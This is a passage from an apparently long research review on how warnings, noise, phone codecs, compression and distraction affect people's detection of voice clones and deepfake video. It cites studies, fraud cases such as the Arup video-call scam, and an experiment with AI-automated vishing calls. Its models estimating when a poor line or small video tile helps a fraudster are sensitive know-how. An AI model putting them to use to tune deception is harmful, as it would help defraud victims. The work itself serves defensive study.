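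An experiment with video included the control group that the WhatsApp game lacked. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) randomly divided about 1,080 people in Britain into three groups, who watched short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five genuine clips without a warning, and 34.1% reported something out of the ordinary. Another group, also unwarned, saw a deepfake in place of one of the clips, and 32.9% did. The deepfake had no detectable effect on how often people reported something odd. Since about a third of people did so when every clip was real, the 13 complaints about audio in the WhatsApp game might have been just as common without a fake.

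Lewis and colleagues told the remaining group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, while 45% selected more than one clip. Among the unwarned viewers, those who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but the deepfake's presence did not reliably change how often they did so. Knowing about deepfakes seems to have made them more inclined to report something odd, but no better at telling when a deepfake was present.

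### What the warning does to an acceptance rate

A simple model shows how much a warning can matter compared with a channel. Let w be the share of listeners to whom it occurs that a voice might be fake, and let F be the acceptance rate in a test that warns everyone. If all the other listeners accept the voice without question, the acceptance rate without a warning is

A = 1 − w(1 − F).

In the WhatsApp game, 3.2% of players detected the fake voice unprompted, and 84% detected it once they knew there was one. If the unprompted players who wondered about the voice would also have detected the fake 84% of the time, then about 4% of unprompted players wondered about it.

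The table applies the formula to the clones from the Barrington experiment at two acceptance rates. The first, 39%, was measured on clean audio. The second, 64%, is illustrative and assumes that restaurant noise would shift listeners' answers about these clones as it did in the 2021 test.

| Listeners who wonder whether the voice is fake (w) | Accepted, clean audio | Accepted, restaurant noise |
|---|---|---|
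| 100% (a test with a warning) | 39% | 64% |
| 25% | 85% | 91% |
| 4% | 98% | 99% |

The noise adds 25 points to the acceptance rate when everyone is looking for fakes, but only one point when hardly anyone is, because almost everybody then accepts the voice anyway. If unsuspecting victims resemble the players of the WhatsApp game, existing tests understate acceptance far more because they warn people than because they use clean audio. The channel matters mainly for people with some reason for doubt, such as bank staff with fraud training or someone who has just heard an unusual request.

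The model holds w constant across channels, which may be wrong. A glitch could prompt someone to wonder about a voice for the first time. A poor line could also give them an innocent explanation for how the voice sounds, as low audio quality apparently did for a third of the players. People who accept a voice can still refuse the caller's request for other reasons.

Live calls would be the best place to measure w, but the timing of the question matters. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), researchers had an AI system phone people, revealed that the caller was an AI, and only then asked when they had first suspected it. At that point, 35% described the voice as mostly or completely artificial. As in the WhatsApp game, a judgement made after the reveal is weak evidence of what people thought during the call.

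### Distraction and trust cues

Victims of phone deception may also be busy. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) tested whether distraction makes fakes harder to detect. Thirty people listened to four newsreaders and their clones over a laptop's loudspeakers. In one condition they only listened. In another they also watched a changing digit on a screen and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 68% without the extra task and 66% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

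The researchers offer three explanations. The extra task may have been too easy, since only 11 of the 30 found listening alone easier. A second activity may have helped some people to concentrate. Or spotting a clone may use a different kind of attention from watching digits. When the same people heard the voices over news footage that didn't show the speaker, their accuracy rose to 75%. But the footage round always came last and had only eight clips per person. Accuracy had already risen from 65% to 68% between the earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

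These participants knew throughout that they had to look for fakes, even while the digits distracted them. The WhatsApp players could have paid more attention to the voice but had no reason to. The result therefore doesn't show that a distracted victim would do as well.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried to change how much listeners trusted recordings. 47 people acted as content moderators, listening to 20 recordings with faint background sounds and marking any passage that seemed artificial. Five recordings were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed the two. Some participants read that the audio came from a promising new technology, others that it came from someone attacking the platform. Before each recording, they saw either a pleasant or an unpleasant picture, depending on their group. Half of the recordings were labeled as coming from a verified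 source.

None of the three cues had a main effect on detection, but the estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The story about where the audio came from could have changed detection by up to about ten percentage points, which is large given that people marked only 19% of all synthetic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen also suspect that asking people to find fakes made them suspicious from the start, which would have weakened the cues' effects. A caller ID that shows a bank's name could have a much larger effect on someone who isn't looking for fakes.

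Participants marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, compared with 3.6% of the genuine speech, which they marked by mistake. These rates imply a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about −1.6, so participants had some ability to tell the recordings apart but rarely acted on it. They also rated the fully synthetic recordings clearly lower for quality than the genuine ones, which fits this reading. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance, but the 3.6% is a more useful comparison than 50%, because speech in this task counts as genuine unless someone marks it. A participant who marked nothing would have scored 0% on synthetic recordings and 100% on genuine ones.

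Listeners did better when a recording mixed real and synthetic speech. They marked 29% of the synthetic parts and 11% of the genuine parts. The genuine speech may have given them something to compare the synthetic speech with. A caller whose voice is synthetic throughout offers no such comparison.

### Scam scripts and the answer "uncertain"

Bhatti and colleagues used phone-scam scripts, which made the content of their experiment closer to fraud, but they also told their 22 participants to expect both AI and human voices. The participants' accuracy of 37.5% is compatible with the reported d' near zero, though it may seem too low, because they could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers scored as wrong.

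The paper lists the most common answer to each of the 16 clips and the percentage of people who gave it. Combined with the total of 132 correct answers out of 352 (37.5%), those percentages imply that people chose "uncertain" between 11% and 20% of the time. When they chose one of the other two answers, they were right 42% to 47% of the time, which for an unbiased listener means a d' between about −0.4 and −0.15. Bhatti and colleagues found that 37.5% was significantly below a chance level of 50%, but 50% is the wrong baseline for a task with three answers. The experiment shows that people could hardly tell these voices apart, though it gives much weaker evidence that they systematically mistook one kind for the other.

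A difference in recording may also have favoured the AI voices. The researchers added light breathing or background sound to AI clips where the software allowed it, to suggest a real phone call, but told the human speakers to keep background noise to a minimum. Participants often took breaths, pauses and "um" as signs of a person and described very clear voices as artificial. The experiment didn't simulate a phone line. A real call would have made both sets of voices less clear, so the human speakers might have seemed more human.

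Recognising an AI voice doesn't necessarily protect people from fraud. One participant was sure a clip was AI-generated but assumed the bank used it for customer service. Training didn't help much either. Participants who had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme (41%) got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

### Growing suspicion

Unwarned listeners barely seem to consider that a voice might be fake, but people asked to judge recordings have become more suspicious. In the listening game run by Müller and Choong, accuracy on fakes hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, while accuracy on genuine speech fell by almost nine percentage points.

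The fall in sensitivity, from a d' of about 1.2 to 0.9, would on its own have raised the acceptance rate for fakes from 27% to about 32%. The rate rose only to 29% because listeners also became more inclined to answer "fake". This offset most of the effect of the better fakes, but it also led listeners to reject more genuine speech.

An acceptance rate therefore depends on both the generator and how suspicious people were in the year of the test. If the Barrington clones were played to listeners whose bias had moved as far towards "fake" as it did in the game, their acceptance rate would fall from 39% to about 36%, even though the clones were the same. That drop is as large as the effect of the 2015 phone filter on the same clones in the earlier illustration. A developer who tested an old model on clean speech in 2021 and a new one over a phone codec in 2026 could easily mistake a change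 in public suspicion for an effect of the codec.

The mix of fakes also affects the rate. In the 2026 round, players accepted as real about 35% of the fakes from commercial services and from systems built like language models, but 25% of those from older types of generator. If Müller and Choong had replayed some of the 2021 clips, both real and fake, they could have measured the change in listeners separately from the change in material.

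How suspicious people should be depends on how many fakes they expect. Half of the clips in the game were fake. If only one call in a hundred were fake, a listener with a d' of 0.9 would make the fewest mistakes by believing practically every voice. That would be sensible for ordinary calls, but it would let almost every fraudster through. As cloned voices become more common on the phone, people have reason to judge a voice fake on weaker evidence, so even an acceptance rate that was accurate when measured will go out of date.

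The game cannot show how far suspicion has spread to ordinary calls, because players had to judge every clip. People may doubt a recording when a website asks them to and still never question a voice on the phone. If so, their bias in the model above would have changed while w stayed close to zero, and an unwarned victim in 2026 would be about as easy to fool as one in 2021. Measuring w again would require another experiment with a cover story, and such experiments become harder to design as more people learn that researchers and criminals both use cloned voices.

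## Whether a poor line makes a caller more or less persuasive

The British executive in the 2019 case refused a second payment even though the voice had not made him suspicious. A fraudster therefore needs more than a convincing voice. The victim must also make out the words, believe the request and act on it. If each step depends on the one before, the share of people who comply is

P(comply) = P(understand) × P(accept the voice) × P(believe the request) × P(act),

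where each factor counts only the people who got past the previous step. Listening tests measure the second factor. A poor line could raise it by hiding a clone's flaws and still lower the product, because people who struggle to hear a caller may also trust the caller less.

### Understanding the words

Noise makes all speech harder to follow, but it seems to affect cloned voices less than human ones. Adank and Wang (2026), in *Voice clones are easier to understand in noise than their human originals*, used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of ten English speakers. They mixed the human and cloned speech with steady noise at four levels, from +3 dB (speech with about twice the power of the noise) to −6 dB (about a quarter). Eighty listeners each heard 40 human and 40 cloned sentences and typed out what they heard.

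*AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that listeners got 67.5% of the words right for the clones and 54.1% for the original speakers. The 13.4-percentage-point difference matches the published abstract, which says the clones were "up to 13.4%" more intelligible. The preprint, *Cloned voices are easier to understand in noise than their human originals*, and the press release, AIP Publishing's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), say up to 20%.

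The 13.4 points appears to be the average over all four noise levels, despite the words "up to", while 20% is probably the largest gap at any one level. In an interview for Across Acoustics' *How Intelligible Are Cloned Voices?*, Adank said the gap reached 20% "in some conditions" and gave scores of 65% and 85% as an example. If one level had a 20-point gap, the other three would average about 11 points. The benefit also ranged from about 5% to 23% across speakers, and the clones differed less in intelligibility than the people they copied.

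A modest advantage on each word can add up over a whole request. Suppose a victim must understand three key words, and each has the same independent chance of being understood. At the average scores in the experiment, the victim would understand all three 31% of the time from a clone and 16% of the time from the real person. In practice, the victim can use the rest of a sentence to work out a word, and on a live call can ask the caller to repeat it.

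The clones sounded smoother, with less variation in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. According to the preprint, they also had stronger harmonics relative to noise between 500 and 3,500 Hz. Nearly all of that range fits within a narrowband phone call. A mobile codec might even suit such a voice, since it saves bits by treating the buzz of the vocal folds as regular. But Adank and Wang didn't test a codec, and they couldn't adjust the commercial cloning software to check which features caused the benefit.

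The follow-up preprint, *Perceptual adaptation and transfer of learning for noise‑vocoded cloned and human voices*, removed most of the harmonics and fine spectral detail by noise vocoding, which divides speech into frequency bands and fills each with noise that rises and falls as the speech did. With only six bands, the clones still had 13% higher accuracy scores among 80 new listeners. Smooth harmonics therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A phone codec preserves far more detail than six bands of noise, so the advantage could well survive an ordinary call.

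In the follow-up, *Perceptual Adaptation to Noise-Vocoded Voice Clones* (2026), listeners improved by about 8% to 10% over their first 40 sentences, whether they heard human voices or clones first. They also understood human voices about 10% better if they had already heard the clones. The experiment was published in a journal in July.

The advantage may not hold for every clone. Adank mentioned another study that had not really found it, and suspected that the researchers had given the cloning system too little speech. She also wanted to test speakers who were not voice actors. But her team found the same effect with 40 listeners aged 45 to 65, with American listeners and, in a pilot, with an open-source cloning system. The main experiment used sentences read aloud in steady noise, so it is weak evidence about casual speech in a busy restaurant.

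The 80 listeners in the main experiment did not know that some voices were cloned, and none mentioned clones when Adank asked at the end whether anything had seemed strange. After she told them, they picked the human voice in 70.4% of pairs, which implies a sensitivity (d') of about 0.76, close to the 0.7 for the Barrington clones. They could hear some difference when they listened for it, but, much like the players of the WhatsApp game, they did not mention it after concentrating on the words.

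### Believing the speaker

People tend to trust a message less when it feels hard to process, which psychologists call low fluency, even if the difficulty comes from something irrelevant, such as the font or the microphone. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz tested this with recordings of scientists. According to USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), 97 people watched two conference talks, one with good sound and one with poor sound, and 99 others heard radio interviews altered in the same way. People rated both the scientists and their research less favourably when the sound was poor.

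Later experiments report the effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings measured in standard deviations. This is different from d', which measures sensitivity in telling real from fake. If d is 0.4, a random listener to the clear version gives a higher rating than a random listener to the poor version about 61% of the time.

In one experiment in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021), people acting as jurors heard two children describe everyday events, one in clear audio and one with an echo. The echo lowered their ratings of how easy the child was to understand from 4.1 to 2.0 out of 5. It lowered their ratings of the child's credibility, reliability and trustworthiness much less, from 4.1 to 3.7 on average (d = 0.32).

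In another experiment, people read about a driver who had hit a child, then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness, one clearly and the other with poor audio. The witnesses disagreed about how far away the car had been. Bild and colleagues analysed only the 118 people who could repeat both distances correctly, so missing the key fact cannot explain the results. These people still trusted the witness with poor audio less (d = 0.55), and their judgements of the driver's guilt moved towards the account they had heard clearly. Audio quality can therefore affect how people use a statement as well as how they rate the speaker.

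Poor audio also impaired memory. When asked which facts a child had mentioned, people recognised 72% of them after clear audio and 66% after poor audio, and their false recognitions rose from 32% to 38%. The loss was large when the poor recording came first, before people knew there would be a memory test, but not detectable when it came second. The experiment doesn't support the suggestion in some earlier research that difficulty makes people think more carefully, which might protect a fraud victim. However, remembering facts is a different task from spotting a suspicious request.

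Knowing about the effect does not seem to prevent it. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018) showed people four short interviews, two of which had static, frozen pictures and poorer image quality. People could still hear every word, but they rated the candidates in those two interviews as less hirable (d = 0.42). When the researchers warned a new group not to let the quality bias them, the effect was just as large (d = 0.47). Ratings of likeability hardly changed in either experiment.

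In these court and interview experiments, each person heard both good and bad audio, and the contrast may have made the bad audio seem worse than it would to a fraud victim, who hears only one caller. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, avoided this contrast by giving each listener a single recording, either clear or with the tinny sound of a cheap microphone. Across their experiments, more than 5,100 people judged a job applicant, a possible romantic partner or someone describing a car accident, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. Listeners rated the tinny voices lower in all three roles, whether the voice was human or computer-generated.

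A smaller replication did not find the effect. Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, used the job application from the original study, read in a human voice and a computer voice. The average hireability rating was 68.4 out of 100 with clear audio and 66.5 with tinny audio, a difference that chance could easily explain.

| Study | Poor audio or video | Judgement | People | Cohen's d |
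|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiechter and colleagues, no warning | Static, frozen picture | Hireability | 97 | 0.42 |
| Fiechter and colleagues, warning | Static, frozen picture | Hireability | 96 | 0.47 |
| Bild and colleagues, child witnesses | Echo | Credibility and trust | 157 | 0.32 |
| Bild and colleagues, adult witnesses | Echo | Accuracy and trust | 118 | 0.55 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, human voice | Tinny sound | Hireability | 600 | 0.35 |
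| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, computer voice | Tinny sound | Hireability | 1,200 | 0.43 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, computer voice | Tinny sound | Intelligence | 1,200 | 0.20 |
| Barnstone, both voices | Tinny sound | Hireability | 217 | 0.14 |

The replication's confidence interval runs from a d of about −0.1 to 0.4, so it is consistent with both no effect and the 0.35 that Walter-Terrill and colleagues found for the human voice. Barnstone suggests that people may have grown used to bad sound on video calls since the original team registered its experiments in 2021. If so, the penalty for a poor line may be smaller now. Fiechter and colleagues note that other researchers have failed to replicate several fluency effects in reading, so the larger values in the table may be too high.

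Poor sound seems to hurt human and artificial voices about equally. In the original experiments, the effect was d = 0.35 for the human applicant and 0.43 for the computer voice, and Barnstone found no sign that the effect differed between them. OpenAI found that, in clean audio, GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the persuasive effect of human clips. If a bad line weakens both by a similar proportion, that ratio would hold over the phone, even though the absolute effect would be smaller. However, the computer voice in these experiments was obviously artificial, and the listeners were rating an applicant rather than changing their political views.

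### Glitches on video calls

The failing video call in the 2021 listening test made even genuine speech sound synthetic. Much milder faults can reduce trust when nobody is looking for fakes. According to Columbia Business School, Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson ran ten studies of glitches, including experiments that placed faults of less than a second in natural pauses so that viewers missed no words.

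Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 497 people received health advice over a simulated video call. After a smooth call, 77% felt confident about working with the health professional, compared with 61% after a glitchy one. Assuming a normal distribution, the difference is about 0.46 standard deviations, similar to the larger effects of poor audio. In other experiments, more than 3,000 people watched job interviews and were less likely to recommend a candidate whose call had glitches.

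The researchers also examined transcripts of 472 online parole hearings. People received parole in 60% of the hearings without a reported glitch and 48% of those with one. All the hearings used the same institutional internet service, so connection quality was less likely to reflect differences between the prisoners. But a glitch appeared in the transcript only if someone mentioned it, and people may mention glitches more often in hearings that are already going badly. The experiments are therefore better evidence that glitches cause the loss of trust.

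Brucks and her co-authors attribute the loss to uncanniness, the eerie feeling when a face or voice suddenly behaves unnaturally. The glitches people found most uncanny predicted the worst hiring judgements. Freezes of under a second could be more unsettling than freezes of several seconds, perhaps because a long freeze is more obviously a technical fault. Glitches did no harm when viewers saw a shared screen or slides instead of a person.

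A glitch might make a viewer uneasy about a real person as well as a fake one, so a fraudster who adds faults to a video call to hide flaws in the fake may lose some of the victim's trust. Viewers in the experiments were judging strangers, so the results do not show how much trust a victim would lose if they believed a relative or manager was speaking.

### Delay and turn-taking

In a live conversation the caller must also answer at the right moment. A clip test leaves this out, so a voice that sounds perfect in a clip can still give itself away by pausing too long or talking over the other person. A phone connection adds its own delay, which makes a slow reply harder to interpret. After the victim stops speaking, the silence lasts

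heard gap = reply time + 2 × one-way delay,

because the question must travel to the caller and the answer must travel back. A person who replies after 0.2 seconds over a line with a delay of 0.3 seconds in each direction leaves a gap of 0.8 seconds. An AI system that needs 0.7 seconds leaves the same gap over a line with a delay of 0.05 seconds. The victim cannot tell from that one pause whether the caller or the connection is slow. Long delays also cause people to interrupt each other by accident, since each hears too late that the other has started to speak.

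People don't entirely excuse the other speaker for a slow connection. Fiechter and colleagues cite an experiment by Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn in which a brief lag made conversation partners feel less solidarity with each other. In the 1,645 archived video conversations that Brucks and her co-authors analysed, people who experienced glitches liked their partners less and felt less heard. Both studies involved human partners, and no published study appears to have measured how often people blame the connection for an AI system's pauses, or how long a pause must be before they suspect a machine.

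The most relevant test of spoken AI conversation removed most of these timing clues. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people in 20- to 60-second conversations with nine AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the systems to play human roles, such as a friend back from a holiday, and discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI. They then made the gaps between turns similar and left out many human conversations with interruptions. In an online game, 397 players listened to these and other recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human.

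Players judged the AI systems human in 7% to 31% of cases, and real people human in 87% of cases in English and 70% in Chinese. The best system had a d' of roughly 1.0 to 1.6, depending on which human rate applies, so even it was easier to detect than the clones in the Barrington experiment. The systems scored close to people on logical coherence and remembering what had been said, but worse on rhythm, intonation, emotion and the personality they conveyed. They also used few hesitations or vague expressions.

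Li and colleagues also had speech synthesisers perform complete two-person scripts, with gaps of 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns. Players judged these voices human more often than they did most of the conversational systems, though less often than real people. This suggests that good synthetic speech isn't enough for a convincing conversation, even with the timing corrected. A phone line would probably hide little of the problem, since codecs preserve rhythm and intonation much better than breaths and other faint sounds.

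A live call could be harder for an AI system than this test because the system would have to manage its own pauses and interruptions. It could also be easier, because the players knew to look for machines and, unlike someone on a call, did not have to think of replies. The game's results run only to September 2025, before OpenAI released its GPT-Live models, so the systems tested are also dated.

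Players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar, while education and gender made little difference. An average acceptance rate may therefore understate the risk to people who have rarely heard an AI system speak.

### Doing what the caller asks

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* measured compliance directly. Many of its 240 participants gave the AI caller sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about phone fraud. Some of those who complied may have later described the voice as artificial.

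That experiment varied the level of warning, not the line quality. No published experiment appears to have varied line quality in automated calls and measured how many people complied.

The existing results can at least show why it is uncertain whether a poor line makes a caller more or less persuasive. This example reuses the earlier model of unwarned listeners, with the same illustrative acceptance rates for the Barrington clones on clean audio and in restaurant noise. It also assumes that a poor line reduces belief in the request from 77% to 61%, the fall in confidence that glitches caused in the health-advice experiment. Multiplying acceptance by belief gives the following shares.

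| Listeners who wonder whether the voice is fake (w) | Accept and believe, clean line | Accept and believe, poor line |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 39% |
| 25% | 65% | 56% |
| 4% | 75% | 60% |

A poor line helps the fraudster more when more listeners are looking for fakes, because the noise hides the clone's flaws. If fewer than about 64% of listeners wonder whether the voice is fake, the loss of trust caused by the poor line outweighs this benefit. With a smaller loss of trust, equal to a d of 0.2, the threshold falls to about 30%.

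A listening test whose participants have been warned about clones could therefore suggest that noise makes a clone more dangerous, even when the same noise would make it less effective against unsuspecting people. The figures combine results from different tasks, and confidence in a health professional is only a rough substitute for belief in a fraudster's request. They also leave out words the victim misses. Missed words would make a caller on a poor line less persuasive, though the effect would be smaller for a clone than for a real caller if the advantage Adank and Wang found for clones carries over to the phone.

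## How low resolution and compression affect the detection of fake images and video

In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering and design firm Arup joined a video conference in which all the other participants were deepfakes, including the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Fortune (2024), he put aside his suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transactions. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* adds that the fake CFO spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry.

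Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) and other outlets that the fraudsters had taken footage of the executives from YouTube and recorded the fakes in advance, without any dialogue with the victim. An early report by Kong had the headline *'Everyone looked real'*, but the resolution, bitrate and size of each face on the employee's screen do not appear to be public. The fakes may have been good enough to pass in high definition, or a small, blurry picture may have hidden their flaws.

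### What a small, compressed picture leaves out

Downscaling replaces several neighbouring pixels with one. If a group call shows a 1920 × 1080 recording in a 320 × 180 tile, each pixel in the tile stands for 36 in the recording. A seam four pixels wide, where a swapped face meets the real neck, shrinks to less than one pixel. Pores, single hairs and small errors around the lips and eyes blur into their surroundings.

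A video codec then compresses what is left. H.264, one of the most common, divides each frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. It predicts each block from its neighbours or from a shifted part of another frame, and codes only the error in that prediction. The encoder describes the error as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength X of each pattern to a multiple of a step size Δ:

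X̂ = Δ · round(X/Δ).

The codec rounds the strength of each pattern in the image to the nearest multiple of a step, so patterns weaker than half a step disappear. The step doubles for every six points on the codec's quality scale, where higher numbers mean heavier compression. Going from 23, which looks almost perfect, to 40 makes the step about seven times as large. A faint texture with a strength of 20 is rounded to 18 when the step is 9, but to 0 when the step is 64. Heavy compression replaces such textures with smooth patches and visible block edges, in genuine video as well as fake.

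Head movements, blinks, speech timing and behaviour mostly survive low resolution and compression, at least until the connection starts dropping frames. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested automatic detectors on videos put through simulated chains of social media uploads. They measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so 0.5 is guessing. WaveRep, which looks for fine texture, fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 within five uploads. D3, which measures how frames change over time, started lower but stayed near 0.69 throughout.

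Compression weakens other detectors by varying amounts. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports that three published detectors lost 0.13 to 0.22 in AUC when the compression setting rose from 23 to 40. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), the average loss on whole videos was 2.2% at a setting of 35 and 7.5% at 45. *DiffFake* (2025) attributes such losses to compression destroying the generator's artefacts. *D2Fusion* (2025) shows examples of fakes that its detector caught at high quality but missed at low quality.

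### Poor generators and poor channels

Studies use "low quality" for both badly made fakes and badly transmitted ones, but the two should affect detection in opposite ways. For *Deepfake detection*, Korshunov and Marcel (2020) hand-picked 60 deepfakes and 60 genuine videos from a Facebook collection. People detected 24% of the high-quality deepfakes and 71% of the lower-quality ones, according to *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* The lower-quality fakes were easier to spot because their flaws came from the generator. Compression, by contrast, damages genuine video too and can hide a generator's flaws.

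Low video quality can also come from the camera. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) asked 100 people to judge whether videos that volunteers had filmed at home were real or fake, and another 100 to do the same for a benchmark of YouTube footage. Average accuracy was 78.4% on the home videos and 74.3% on the benchmark. The two sets used different manipulation tools, so the difference in accuracy is not evidence that a low-quality camera helps viewers.

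### Compressed still frames in 2019

Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, isolated the channel by showing people the same kinds of manipulation at three compression levels. The 204 participants, mostly computer science students, each judged 60 still frames, about half of them genuine. Each frame disappeared after two, four or six seconds. Accuracy was 68.7% on uncompressed frames, 66.6% at a setting of 23 and 58.7% at 40. (In an earlier version of the paper, Rössler and colleagues gave 72%, 71% and 61%, from 143 people and three manipulation methods instead of four.)

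The appendix lists the answers for each method, so readers can estimate sensitivity (d'). DeepFakes (here a specific program) and FaceSwap replace one person's face with another's. Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the face and change its expression.

| Images | Judged real, uncompressed | Judged real, setting 23 | Judged real, setting 40 | d', uncompressed | d', setting 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
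| Genuine | 78% | 75% | 62% | | |
| DeepFakes | 22% | 22% | 27% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| FaceSwap | 24% | 25% | 36% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Face2Face | 50% | 50% | 56% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| NeuralTextures | 68% | 69% | 61% | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Under heavy compression, people caught more of the fake images made with NeuralTextures, but only because they had become more suspicious of all images. They also rejected many more genuine images, and their ability to tell the two apart fell to almost nothing.

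Viewers kept more of their sensitivity to face replacements than to changed expressions. Rössler and colleagues point out that the expression methods leave only subtle visual artefacts, which a codec can easily remove, while a face that doesn't suit the head remains visible. The results partly support the earlier argument that a poor channel does little to make strong fakes harder to detect. An unbiased viewer's accuracy would fall by an estimated 6 percentage points for NeuralTextures, the most convincing method, compared with 10 to 14 for the other three.

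Heavy compression left some evidence that people failed to use. XceptionNet, a neural network trained to detect fake images, still correctly classified about 81% of heavily compressed frames, giving genuine and fake images equal weight.

Few single uploads would degrade a video as much as the heavy compression in the 2019 study, which lowered people's accuracy by ten points. Liu and colleagues measured the compression settings of six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X, and found values between 10 and 24. The scale isn't identical across codecs, but these values are much closer to the study's light compression, which lowered accuracy by two points. Repeated uploads or a video call on a poor connection could degrade the video more.

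Screen size may matter too. On uncompressed frames, the 99 people who used a PC had a d' of about 1.1, compared with 0.9 for the 105 who used a phone. The gap almost vanished at a compression setting of 40, which would make sense if a small screen mainly hides detail that heavy compression has already removed. But the two groups may have differed in other ways.

All of this concerns still images and manipulation methods from 2019. Current fakes have different flaws, and a still frame cannot show unnatural movement.

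### Recorded video

*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) found that compressing video at a setting of 40 made deepfakes harder for people to detect. The study used silent 12-second clips of faces and excluded fakes that had glaring faults or were indistinguishable from the original. On ordinary clips, people caught 73% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28% of the genuine videos, a d' of 1.29 with almost no bias. Detection also got worse when fakes were rarer, when each clip was shown for only two seconds, and when viewers were given digits to count.

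*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment to vary resolution directly. Each of 271 people rated 20 silent five-second clips on a scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera". The clips came from a pool that included every video in both low and high resolution. People's AUC was more than 0.08 higher at high resolution.

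That AUC measures the performance of a crowd rather than a single viewer, because Hasan and colleagues averaged about 17 ratings for each clip before calculating it. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, which helps explain the overall AUC of 0.93. Their reported d' of 7.0 isn't comparable with the other values here, because the crowd misjudged almost no genuine clips. The formula for d' uses the z-score of that error rate, and z(0%) is minus infinity, so the result depends on the small number substituted for zero.

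Postiglione and colleagues found a larger difference linked to the size of the face in the frame. On the YouTube benchmark, accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. Blur and sharpness had no statistically significant effect. If the result also holds for video calls, a deepfake shown in a small window could be harder to detect even on a perfect connection. But the study did not vary face size experimentally, and videos with small faces may be harder to judge for other reasons.

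People may still recognise deepfakes despite some blur because they judge the face as a whole. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites work by Groh and colleagues in which turning faces upside down or hiding part of them made deepfakes harder to recognise. Compression removes fine detail long before it distorts the arrangement of a face.

Random transmission errors can be worse than blur for human viewers. In *Human vs. Automatic Detection of Deepfake Videos Over Noisy Channels*, Prasad, Hadar and colleagues (2022) showed 192 people real and fake videos with and without distortions. Random channel noise heavily distracted the viewers, but the neural networks classified the distorted videos perfectly, even when trained only on clean ones. This is the opposite of what happened to WaveRep, and it suggests that detectors' results predict human performance as poorly for video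 as they do for phone calls.

Liu and colleagues tested 212 students and 13 AI specialists on 22 clips from their collection of re-encoded videos, whose fakes come from the newest generators. Participants were right 54.7% of the time. They judged 55% of the fakes and 67% of the genuine clips to be real, which implies a d' of only about 0.3. The specialists did no better than the students. Nobody was shown uncompressed versions, so the generators alone may account for the result. Comparing it with other experiments wouldn't show whether compression contributed, because *Is this real?* (2026) lists earlier studies of deepfake video with average accuracies from 58% to 89%.

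### Less evidence or a lean towards "real"

In the 2019 study, compression made people less able to tell real from fake and less inclined to answer "real". Averaged over the four methods, d' fell from about 1.0 for uncompressed frames to 0.4 at a compression setting of 40, while response bias (c) moved from −0.28 to −0.09. People accepted 41% of fakes as real without compression and 45% at the setting of 40. With unchanged bias, they would have accepted about 52%, so the change in bias offset most of the effect of their reduced ability to tell real from fake.

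In the speech experiments, restaurant noise shifted bias the other way and the phone filter hardly changed it. The closest parallel is the failing video call, where listeners seem to have taken glitches for signs of synthesis. Viewers may have read smooth skin and block edges the same way. A test using only uncompressed images would have understated acceptance of the 2019 fakes by four points and overstated acceptance of genuine images by 16.

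Hasan and colleagues' result also points to lost evidence, because AUC doesn't depend on where viewers draw the line between "real" and "fake". For the same reason, it can't show whether that line moved. Postiglione and colleagues' face-size comparison gives only accuracy, so it can't distinguish lost evidence from a shift in the line. Prasad and colleagues' abstract says that noise "heavily distracted" the viewers in their experiment, which doesn't distinguish the two either.

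As in most of the listening tests, these viewers knew they were looking for fakes, so their suspicion of compressed images may not carry over to an ordinary video call.

### Live face-swaps

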